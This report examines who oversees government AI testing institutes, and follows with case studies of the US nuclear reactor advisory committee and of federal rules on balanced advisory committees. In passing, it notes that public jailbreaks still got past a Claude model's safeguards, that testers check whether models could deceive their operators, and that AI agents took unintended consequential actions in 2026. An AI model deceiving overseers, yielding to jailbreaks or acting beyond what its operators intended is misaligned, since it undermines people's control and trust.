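# Outside Oversight of Government AI Institutes: Advisory Committees, Inspectors General, Auditors and Parliaments

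## Outside overseers and the AI institutes they watch

An AI institute is a government body that tests, evaluates or sets standards for advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and other countries followed. The three that deal most directly with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the parts of the European Union's AI Office that evaluate models.

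All three institutes rely on the companies they assess for much of what they know, which raises the question of who checks the institutes. The possible overseers are mostly old kinds of institution (advisory committees, auditors, parliaments) that governments set up for other agencies. Some are wholly outside government, while others, such as the inspector general of a US department, are inside the department but outside the institute.

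### The three institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the House of Commons, describes AISI's primary role as testing new models before and after release. Testers try to find out, for example, whether a model would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, how easily a user can break its safeguards, and whether it could deceive the people running it. Under its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release one.

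AISI has no basis in statute, so ministers can reshape or close it on their own. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, on 21 July 2026 and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, as the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). Four months later, the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a letter from AISI's two directors, still placed the institute in the old department.

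The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

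In November 2024 the institute published an early evaluation, which tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Brookings's *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the testers compared the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development with those of earlier models. They also attacked its safeguards and found that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) still worked.

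CAISI both tests American AI models and defends their developers' interests abroad, and these roles can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's description of itself, calls it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

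CAISI has no statutory basis either. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, points out that no law requires the rest of the government or the companies to listen to it. When the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, CAISI was only peripherally involved. That month, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

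The EU AI Office has a much stronger legal basis. It is part of the directorate-general for digital policy in the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission created the Office by a decision of January 2024. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, then gave the Office tasks and the Commission powers to support them. Through the Office, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Office also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so its mission is mixed too.

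### Dependence and capture

The institutes depend on companies most plainly for access to models. AISI cannot compel a company to hand one over. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The request could work only because the companies were free to refuse AISI. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reports later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

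Nobody has to make a threat for this to matter. An official who is about to publish a harsh report on one model knows that the institute will want early access to the next one. (That is an incentive, and no proof that anyone has yielded to it. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by AISI in the documents that accompany their models, which at least shows that AISI goes on finding faults and telling the companies about them.)

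Confidentiality is harder for outsiders to assess. An institute that tests an unreleased model learns trade secrets and often finds weaknesses that an attacker could use, so it has good reasons to keep both confidential. But the same secrecy can hide a weak test or a generous interpretation of the results. Sometimes outsiders cannot see the terms on which testing takes place. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

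Few researchers know how to probe a frontier model, and most of them work for developers, have worked for them, or could earn more by joining them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector. AISI's founding paper included plans for companies to lend it staff. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The EU's legal powers are of limited help here because the AI Office can order a developer to produce documents but still has to hire someone who can tell what is missing from them.

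Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, because companies supply most of the facts, colleagues and future jobs, and officials can come to see a problem as the companies do. Capture is easier to allege than to prove, since a lenient report on a model may be correct, and close cooperation with a developer may be the only way to run a good test. To tell the difference, someone has to examine how the institute reached its conclusion, including which tests it ran, what it left out, who asked for changes and what happened to the draft.

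Political pressure is a separate problem, though it can have the same result. CAISI staff were recently told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics in the story fear that the administration might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money, and both could be right. Companies within the industry also have different interests. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. An overseer that checked only for leniency towards developers in general would miss officials favouring one company over another.

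### Five kinds of overseer

An **expert committee** is made up of people chosen for their expertise, each giving a personal judgment. It normally receives whatever papers and briefings the agency decides to share, and gives its advice in letters or reports. Most such committees are strictly advisory, meaning the agency can reject their recommendations and often doesn't have to respond. A statute can make a committee much stronger, as with the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews nuclear safety questions.

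A **stakeholder forum** looks similar, and officials sometimes confuse the two. Its members represent companies, trade unions, consumer groups or other interests. The forum receives drafts and consultation papers and gives opinions, to which the agency seldom has to reply. These opinions help the agency learn who would object to a plan and why, but they are a poor way to settle whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

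An **inspector general** is an official inside a US department who audits and investigates it, and who reports to both its head and Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general covers NIST and CAISI. By law, an inspector general has access to the department's records and can subpoena documents from outside it, including from companies. The inspector general then writes an audit or investigation report, usually with recommendations. The department must decide what to do about each recommendation within six months, and the inspector general tells Congress which ones still await a decision. The UK and the EU have internal auditors and fraud investigators, but no exact counterpart who reports to both the head of a department and the legislature.

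A **national auditor** works from outside the executive. The US has the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress; the UK has the National Audit Office and the EU the European Court of Auditors. They have legal rights to see records, and they publish reports on how agencies spend money and whether programmes work. When the GAO makes recommendations, the head of the agency must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about them. In the UK, a parliamentary committee uses the auditor's reports to question the department's most senior official. The British auditor may not question the merits of a policy objective. It could examine whether AISI runs its tests competently, but not whether voluntary testing is the right policy.

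A **legislative committee** is made up of members of a parliament. UK select committees take written and oral evidence, call ministers and officials as witnesses, and publish reports that the government is expected, by convention, to answer within two months. Committees of the US Congress can issue subpoenas, and their members can write the law and the budget under which an agency works.

These bodies differ in their powers to see information, publish, require a reply, and block a decision. The entries below describe the usual case, but some statutes make exceptions.

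| Overseer | See information | Publish | Require a reply | Block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert committee | What the agency shares, unless a statute grants more | Usually | Seldom | No |
| Stakeholder forum | Drafts and briefings | Often | Seldom | No |
| Inspector general | Department's records, by law | Yes, with sensitive parts removed | Yes | No |
| National auditor | Agency's records, by law | Yes | Yes, directly or through the legislature | No |
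| Legislative committee | Can call for witnesses and papers | Yes | By convention in the UK, by political pressure or subpoena in the US | Not alone; the full legislature can change the law or the budget |

The last column is nearly empty, but this matters less for AI institutes than it would for a licensing agency, because AISI and CAISI do not approve models and so there is no approval to block. Their main decisions are less visible: which models to test, how hard to push, what to publish, what to tell ministers and what to promise a company in return for access. An overseer cannot act on a decision it never hears about, whatever its formal powers, so the power to see information comes before the other three.

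Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Members of Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press, but their questions did not by themselves restore publication. In November the AP still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. NIST is taking public comment on the center's draft evaluation guidance until February 2027, but that guidance covers how to test models and does not report results.

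### Which body is being checked, and by whom

Overseeing an AI institute is a different job from overseeing AI companies, and a government can have plenty of company oversight but almost no oversight of its institute. An expert panel that warns the AI Office that a model is dangerous is helping the Office oversee a developer, while an auditor who asks why the Office did nothing about the warning is overseeing the Office itself.

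The institutes need watching for reasons besides softness towards companies. AISI handles the same risky systems as the developers. In the summer of 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a September statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, includes incidents reported by AISI itself alongside those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

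Advising an agency also differs from checking it. An adviser helps the agency do its work better, usually by invitation and before a decision. A checker examines what the agency has done and tells somebody else. One rough test is who receives the report. A body that reports only to the head of the institute is an adviser. If the report also goes to a legislature or the public, the institute has to take account of readers it did not choose. Many bodies do both jobs, and the two conflict somewhat. Officials speak more freely to a committee that will keep their doubts private, but that privacy makes the committee less useful as a check.

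Outside oversight does not help if the overseer depends on the same companies as the institute. Suppose an institute is deciding how bad a cyber test result must be before it warns ministers, and developers want the threshold set high. Without an advisory committee, officials who gave way would have to defend the choice as their own. Suppose instead that there is a committee, and people from those developers hold most of its seats. The committee recommends the high threshold, perhaps sincerely. The officials can then say they followed outside expert advice, and a legislator who might have questioned the decision sees an endorsement and moves on. The companies have gained a second way to influence the institute, and the decision is harder to challenge than it would have been without the committee.

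Keeping the companies' people off a committee could address this problem, but it would also exclude many of the people best able to spot a weak test, because they learned how at a frontier developer. Without them, the committee may approve whatever the institute presents and could end up as dependent on the institute's staff as the staff are on the companies.

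## The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants in the United States. Most expert committees have to wait for an agency to ask their opinion, but since 1957 the law has required the ACRS to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor and to report on it in public. The NRC cannot skip this review, though it is free to reject the committee's advice.

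The committee's position is weakening. In one week of November 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to loosen the requirement, and the NRC announced a rule that narrows what the committee reviews.

### The Fermi dispute and the law of 1957

The committee is older than the NRC. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a panel under the physicist Edward Teller to advise on reactor hazards. In 1953 it merged that panel with a second one, on reactor sites, to form the ACRS. The new committee had no basis in statute. The AEC decided what to send it and whether anyone else would see its advice.

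In January 1956 a consortium led by the utility Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor named after Enrico Fermi on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium, a type with little operating history. The ACRS reported in June that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC did not publish the report. One of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, told Congress about it, and Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, took up the matter. In August the AEC granted the construction permit anyway, reasoning that the company could settle the open questions before it applied to operate the reactor.

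So the AEC overruled its experts, as it was entitled to do. The secrecy was what Congress could fix. In 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, a law mainly about who would pay for a nuclear accident, and used it to write the ACRS into the Atomic Energy Act. The same law required public hearings on reactor applications. (Trade unions fought the Fermi permit as far as the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. The containment held and nobody was hurt, so each side could claim some support from the accident.)

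Section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act creates the committee and gives it a general duty to advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. Section 182b requires it to review each application for a construction permit or an operating licence for a commercial power reactor. Its report becomes part of the application's official record and is public except where security classification prevents it. The committee reviews amendments to an existing permit or licence only if the commissioners who head the NRC specifically refer them.

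The most valuable word in section 182b is probably "each", because it makes every application trigger a review without an official having to decide whether to invite outside scrutiny. AISI and CAISI receive no applications, so a law that copied section 182b for an AI institute would need another trigger, such as the start of testing on an unreleased model.

### Members, staff and industry ties

Section 29 allows up to 15 members, whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms. The members elect their own chairman. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is independent of the agency's staff and reports directly to the Commission. It is also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside advisers. Most of its meetings are open, and any member of the public may ask to speak.

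The members are part-time, so it matters who prepares their work. An executive director runs a support office with two branches. According to the NRC, the technical branch plans meetings, deals with the NRC staff and the applicants, and briefs members before they discuss a design. The committee therefore has its own secretariat, but the people who work there are NRC employees.

Members have come from national laboratories, universities, utilities and reactor manufacturers, because that is where people learn how reactors fail. The NRC has never tried to exclude people with these backgrounds, and instead tries to deal with each person's interests individually. It has let people with financial interests in the industry apply, but has warned in its calls for candidates that they might have to sell shares or give up contracts before appointment. A member with a conflict over a particular plant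 sits out that review. For committee members, the Atomic Energy Act relaxes some older criminal restrictions on outside work, but not the general federal ban on taking part in a matter that affects one's own finances.

### The Kemmerer review

In March 2024 TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, applied through a subsidiary to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Like the Fermi plant, it is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The NRC staff accepted the application for detailed review that May, and the law then required the ACRS to review it too.

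The members already knew some of TerraPower's work before the main review in the autumn of 2025. TerraPower had been sending the NRC separate reports on single subjects, and between June 2024 and June 2025 the committee wrote letters on several of them, including those on the fuel and the method for estimating a radioactive release. In October, a subcommittee met for five days to hear TerraPower present its design and the NRC staff present parts of their draft safety evaluation. The full committee, which alone can give the Commission formal advice, took up the application on 5 and 6 November.

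Ten days later Walter Kirchner, chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, signed the letter, published as *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*. The committee supported the permit and agreed with the staff that TerraPower could build the plant in line with the rules. It then described over several pages what TerraPower still had to show.

The largest item concerned containment. Designers of earlier sodium reactors allowed for an accident in which the core melts and collapses into a shape that makes the chain reaction surge, and they built a containment structure with low leakage. TerraPower instead intends to show that such an accident is too improbable to design for, and to rely on a series of barriers, some with higher permitted leak rates than in older plants. The committee thought it reasonable to expect that TerraPower could justify this,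 given other safety improvements in the design, and said it would examine the case again when the company applied to operate the reactor.

Other points were more specific:

- TerraPower's analysis assumed that no more than one control rod would withdraw by mistake. The interlock that prevents a second was not classed as safety equipment. TerraPower said it would review that, and the committee agreed that it should.
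- The backup cooling depends on air moving through long passages, which an outside event could block.
- Sodium burns in air and the fires are hard to fight. The committee wanted more detail on barriers and on how a fire would spread.
- The heat exchanger between the sodium and the plant's molten salt was "one of the least mature elements of the plant".
- For some of the most complex calculations, the preliminary safety report did not discuss uncertainties or margins.

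The committee could support the permit despite these reservations because licensing has two stages. Under NRC rules, a construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval, and TerraPower's subsidiary did not ask. The AEC used much the same reasoning in 1956 to go ahead despite the committee's objection. This time the committee accepted the reasoning, and its reservations were public. The old worry about two-stage licensing remains, which is that refusing an operating licence is harder once a company has spent a great deal of money on building the plant.

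The NRC staff normally answer an ACRS letter in writing, explaining what they will do about each recommendation, but this time the committee wrote that it was not requesting a formal response. The staff completed their final safety evaluation later in November, and the NRC (2025) announced on 1 December that they had found no safety reason to refuse the permit. On 18 December the staff sent the commissioners their main written testimony for the hearing that precedes a permit vote. The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) summarised the committee's conclusions, which the commissioners had also received directly from the committee, and quoted in full its list of subjects for the operating licence. The commissioners make the final decision and are not legally obliged to follow the committee's advice or the staff's.

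It is unclear from the letter alone whether the review changed anything. The committee agreed with the staff on every main conclusion, which could mean that the staff had done the job well, that they had fixed problems when members raised them in meetings, or that the committee was too easily satisfied. The letter did put several promises by TerraPower on the public record, including one to evaluate any accident scenario above a stated radiation dose, however unlikely, and a later reviewer can hold the company to them. The committee also published a detailed technical judgment even though the NRC withheld parts of the application from the public, as it does with trade secrets. AI institutes face a similar confidentiality problem with unreleased models.

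### Changing a safety requirement

The committee's clearest influence came from general problems it noticed while reviewing particular plants. In 1966 it was reviewing Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York, both far more powerful than the first generation of reactors. Regulators had treated the containment building as the last line of defence, but the members now saw that if a reactor this large lost its cooling, the molten core might get through the containment too. They told the AEC that both plants needed better emergency cooling, and the manufacturers improved their designs. The AEC appointed a task force on the subject and in 1973 adopted binding criteria for emergency cooling systems at all plants of the common water-cooled type.

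The committee was also interested in ways to contain a melted core, but the AEC put its effort into preventing the melt instead.

Another case took much longer. In 1969 a consultant to the committee warned that a single fault might stop all the control rods from dropping into the core just when a plant needed to shut down. The committee pressed the point for years. The NRC issued a rule in 1984, the year after the automatic shutdown system had failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey. It would be hard to say how much of that rule was due to the committee and how much to Salem. (Whether advice of this kind usually changes decisions is a question for statistics, and a few memorable cases can't answer it.)

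### Executive Order 14300 and the new rule

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Its premise is that the NRC has given up too much nuclear power to guard against remote risks, and it sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The NRC must cut the ACRS's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" to meet the committee's statutory obligations, and the committee must focus its reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

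The reference to statutory obligations shows that the 1957 law protected part of the committee's work. A president can't repeal section 182b by order, so the committee kept reviewing new reactors, but any work beyond the legal minimum wasn't protected.

Someone still has to decide what the minimum is. The NRC lists two functions on its website, reviewing new reactor facilities and reviewing proposed safety standards, and adds that the Commission may refer other duties. The list omits existing reactors, which section 29 expressly mentions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards opened a 2026 meeting by telling the public that it was giving priority to the same two functions. It also applied the filter to standards. In a 2026 letter on the licensing rules that the NRC has been rewriting under the order, it confined itself to the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" aspects of five topics.

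Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, objected early on. Lyman told Government Executive, in *DOGE reorganization of nuclear regulator prompts concerns*, that the committee had added members and expertise to handle new kinds of reactor and would now have to shed people just as those applications arrived. The Kemmerer review is some evidence against this concern. The committee was already working under the order and looked at only selected parts of the staff's evaluation, yet it still produced a searching letter. But Kemmerer's design was novel in almost every respect, so limiting the review to novel issues excluded little.

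The NRC went further on 12 November 2026, when it announced a rule that focuses the committee on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most useful (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's current chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change in the announcement. The rule is a "direct final rule", which takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. A comment qualifies if, for example, it opposes the rule and gives a reason serious enough to need a substantive answer. The NRC must then withdraw the rule and address the comments before issuing a final version. In another rule made under the same order, the NRC says it uses this procedure for changes it considers non-controversial. That is a surprising description of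 this subject, given what had happened in Congress that summer.

### The Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act

Only an act of Congress can change section 182b. The idea of cutting back the ACRS predates the executive order. The *ACRS Reform Act* (2023), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that did not become law, included a finding that the committee no longer served its original role. Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the current bill on 9 July 2026.

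As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would have reversed the approach taken in 1957. The committee would review an application only "if the Commission specifically requests". It could propose a review but would need the Commission's consent to begin one. Its reports would still be public, but it would not report on applications the Commission did not refer to it. The Commission would also choose the chairman, and members would normally serve no more than two terms.

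When a subcommittee considered that version on 14 July, its senior Democrat, Kathy Castor, supported writing the narrower focus into law but opposed letting the NRC decide when the advisory committee could act, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026). Castor said the proposal would "silence" the advisory committee. In his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) at the same meeting, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full Energy and Commerce Committee, shared the concern but thought changes could address it. Harshbarger promised to work on a compromise. The subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote, the full committee followed at the start of September, and the House passed it in the week of 9 November.

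The House may have changed the most disputed provision before passing the bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* describes the measure as giving the ACRS "new flexibility to decline to review issues that do not merit its attention". By that description, the ACRS would choose what to leave out, whereas in July the choice had belonged to the Commission. This description comes from a press release, however, and the provision's effect will depend heavily on the exact wording of the statute.

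The bill has not become law, and its route through the Senate is unclear. A bipartisan group of senators has proposed a large energy and permitting package, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). Its nuclear title has sections on hearings, uranium enrichment, deadlines and staff pay, and the House's other nuclear bills cover all but one of these subjects. No section is named for the ACRS.

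### Routine review and the choice of cases

One argument for cutting routine review is that the NRC now has many experts of its own, who examine every application before the committee sees it. When Congress made the committee statutory, the government had few such experts and reactors were largely untested. A leaflet from Rep. Harshbarger's office, *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, argues that treating every application equally risks creating a bottleneck, which could delay the committee's review of new designs. This argument has some merit, since a full review of the tenth copy of a reactor that the committee has already studied may well find nothing.

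The Kemmerer review gives some indication of how much time the change would save. The committee's letter came 39 days after the first subcommittee meeting, in a staff review that lasted about a year and a half. The staff finished well ahead of schedule and listed effective coordination with the ACRS among the reasons. The 39-day count leaves out the hours that the staff and the applicant spent preparing for the meetings, and one quick case doesn't show that a long queue of applications would move as fast. Still, the case gives little support to the idea that the committee is what delays reactors.

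The argument about expertise has also weakened lately, because an agency that is losing so many staff has more use for a second opinion. At the July meeting Castor said that the NRC had lost nearly 500 professional staff in two years while more than 100 companies were pursuing advanced reactors.

Opponents of the original bill relied mostly on two recent discoveries. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told the subcommittee that the ACRS had found, on its own, a cooling vulnerability in a small reactor designed by NuScale and a corrosion problem in Kairos Power's Hermes 2. These are good examples of outsiders catching what others had missed, but they are weaker evidence for routine review, because both designs were new and would probably have gone to the committee under any of the proposals. They do support Castor's narrower point that the committee should be able to follow a problem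 without asking permission.

Dresden 3 is a better example for those who want every application reviewed. It was a near copy of Dresden 2, which the committee had cleared only months earlier. The NRC could reasonably have left it off the list under a rule that told members to concentrate on novel issues they had not acted on before. Yet members saw the danger of a melted core getting through the containment during the reviews of Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2. The Indian Point review might have been enough by itself, so the case is only suggestive. Still, it is hard to judge from an application whether a review will raise new issues, because reviewers sometimes see a familiar design differently after learning something new.

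If the NRC decided which issues to refer to the committee, it would refer those its staff had recognised as new and serious, which they were already likely to handle well. It would not refer problems that the staff had overlooked or that the commissioners preferred not to discuss. Commissioners might avoid an issue because asking for an extra safety review would slow licensing and put their jobs at some risk. A few weeks before the July meeting, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and the president had ordered the NRC to license reactors faster.

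## The US rule that advisory committees be fairly balanced

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 applies to about 1,000 committees, including the ACRS, that advise US agencies. Congress passed it after members complained that nobody knew how many committees there were, and that some gave an industry private access to the officials who regulated it. FACA addresses these problems mainly by requiring agencies to announce their committees, open the meetings and release the papers. It also has two rules about membership and influence, which are the closest thing in general US law to a safeguard against captured committees.

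### Balance and influence

Under the U.S. Code (2024), an advisory committee must have a "fairly balanced" membership, judged by the members' points of view and by the committee's functions. It also calls for safeguards to keep the appointing authority and any special interest from inappropriately influencing the committee's advice.

Because the rule refers to a committee's functions, the same members could be balanced for one job and unbalanced for another. A committee on how to test a model's hacking ability needs people who have run such tests, whatever they think of the companies, while a committee on how much risk the public should accept needs a wider range of people. An agency that defines a committee's job narrowly therefore also narrows the range of people it has to invite.

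Congress wrote both duties as instructions to itself. The National Academies' *Science and Technology in the National Interest* (2005) points out that the wording clearly covers committees that Congress establishes. A separate provision requires presidents and agency heads to follow the same guidelines "to the extent applicable" when they create committees on their own, so an agency has some room to argue that a guideline doesn't apply.

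Neither duty sets a quota, bars anyone from industry or includes a method for finding out what candidates think. In 2004 the GAO found that official guidance did not specify what kinds of information would help agencies assess this. Agencies can easily count members by employer, but work history may not reveal a person's views, since a former OpenAI researcher might support the industry or strongly criticize it.

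Some evidence suggests that the balance rule is a weak constraint. Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, looked up the campaign contributions of more than 1,000 randomly selected committee members across four administrations. Despite the rule, membership shifted with the party in the White House. (Campaign contributions are a crude guide to what someone thinks about bacteria in food, say, but it is hard to find another measure that works for every kind of committee.)

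### Setting up and running a committee

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, also writes the government-wide rules on advisory committees. It replaced them in December 2025 with a shorter set. GSA's *Federal Management Regulation* (2025) explains that the agency was removing provisions that no statute requires, in line with the administration's policy of deregulation. Under the new text, in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), an agency that wants to create a committee on its own initiative goes through these steps:

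1. The agency head sends GSA a written finding that the committee is essential and that no other source can supply the advice. It includes the expected cost and the criteria for choosing a balanced membership. GSA can comment but has no veto.
2. The agency publishes the finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. At least seven days later it files a charter with the congressional committees that oversee it, among others. The charter sets out the new committee's duties, budget and reporting line, and the expertise its members need. The committee may not meet before this.
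3. The agency decides which points of view it needs and looks for candidates. The agency head appoints the members, who normally serve "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them.
4. A federal official assigned to the committee calls or approves every meeting, normally approves the agenda, and stays for the whole meeting. The official can also end a meeting in the public interest.
5. The agency announces each meeting at least seven days ahead. Anyone can attend unless the agency head has given written reasons for closing it, under exemptions that cover such things as classified information and trade secrets.
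6. The chairperson certifies detailed minutes within 90 days, even for a closed meeting. Members of the public can ask for the committee's papers without making a freedom-of-information request, though the agency may withhold some of them. After two years the committee expires unless the agency renews it or a statute provides otherwise.

A committee that discussed tests of unreleased AI models would often have grounds to meet in private. It would still have to publish a yearly summary of its work, which is more than the public gets from an informal briefing.

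GSA's rules add some duties to the Act's text. Agencies "should conduct broad outreach" for members, and must write procedures to protect a committee's independent judgment. But the rules state that they create no right enforceable in court. They also leave the appointing authority in a strong position, since the official who must not inappropriately influence the committee also chooses its members, can dismiss them, and has a subordinate who approves its agenda.

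The 2025 revision dropped the requirement that agencies write a membership balance plan, a safeguard that later turned out to matter. Under an earlier version, preserved by FindLaw, an agency had to describe its plan for reaching a fair balance before it set up a committee, and this description became a standard document. Agencies still have to give GSA their selection criteria.

### Whether a court can judge balance

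FACA does not itself give anyone a right to sue. People who think a committee is unbalanced normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful final agency actions. These challengers must show that the imbalance harms them and persuade the court that the law gives it some standard to apply, because judges may not review a decision that Congress left entirely to an agency's discretion.

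The balance requirement has caused the most disagreement. Walters's *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* reports that courts have generally either refused to review balance or deferred heavily to the agency, because they could not find a meaningful standard in the Act's text.

*National Anti-Hunger Coalition* (1983) is an early example of judicial deference. President Reagan had asked a committee of leading business executives to find savings in the federal government. Food aid recipients sued because nobody on the committee represented them. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that people with a direct interest in a committee's work could sue over its balance, but ruled against the recipients because the committee's function was to apply business methods to government costs, and executives were suitable for that.

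The same court could not agree on a rule in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989). Consumer groups had complained that a committee on food bacteria included people from the food industry but no consumer advocate. Judge Friedman thought courts could review a committee's balance, and he found this one balanced enough for its technical job. Judge Silberman thought courts could not review it, because judges have no legal basis for deciding which points of view should be represented. Judge Edwards agreed with Friedman that courts could review balance but would have ruled for the consumer groups, who lost by two votes to one.

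In *Cargill v. United States*, mining companies complained that industry had been excluded from a panel of scientists reviewing a federal study of diesel exhaust and miners' health. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1999) held that it could judge the panel's balance, and accepted a membership of scientists because the job was scientific review. It also let the companies sue over where the agency had filed the panel's charter, because the filing lets the right congressional committee oversee the advisers. In 2008, when public health groups sought a seat on trade advisory committees, the Ninth Circuit disagreed with the Fifth, finding no standard by which a court could judge the groups' claim.

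Challengers finally won a clear case in *NAACP Legal Defense Fund v. Barr* (2020). The Trump administration had set up a commission to study policing whose 18 members all came from law enforcement. A district judge in Washington held that this broke the balance rule and ordered the commission to stop work until it complied. The ruling had limited effect, because the judge later allowed the commission's report to be published with a disclaimer about the violation, and the commission never had to include the people it had left out as members.

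Courts seem able to recognise a committee that contains only one side, but they have been much less willing to say how many seats each side should have. A dispute over an AI institute's committee is more likely to be about the number of seats. An agency that appointed one academic critic alongside several people from developers would be much harder to challenge successfully in court than an agency that appointed no critics.

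### The CDC vaccine committee

The newest test of the rule concerns the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). ACIP has unusual influence for a FACA committee because federal law requires insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends once the CDC's director adopts its recommendations. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members and announced the first replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued the following month.

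In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026) ruled that the medical groups were likely to win. He found that, even on a generous reading, only six of ACIP's 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Others were experts in different fields, including paediatric cardiology, transplant surgery and emergency medicine. He concluded that people from outside a field could not represent a fair balance of the views within it.

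Without a legal standard to apply, Judge Murphy relied on the government's own documents. ACIP's charter listed the kinds of expertise that members should have. Its membership balance plan listed specialties to include and a process for finding candidates, which had usually taken about two years. Kennedy's process had taken less than four months, and the department had not advertised for candidates in the Federal Register or explained why it departed from the plan. Murphy treated the unexplained departure as strong evidence of a violation, without treating the plan itself as binding law.

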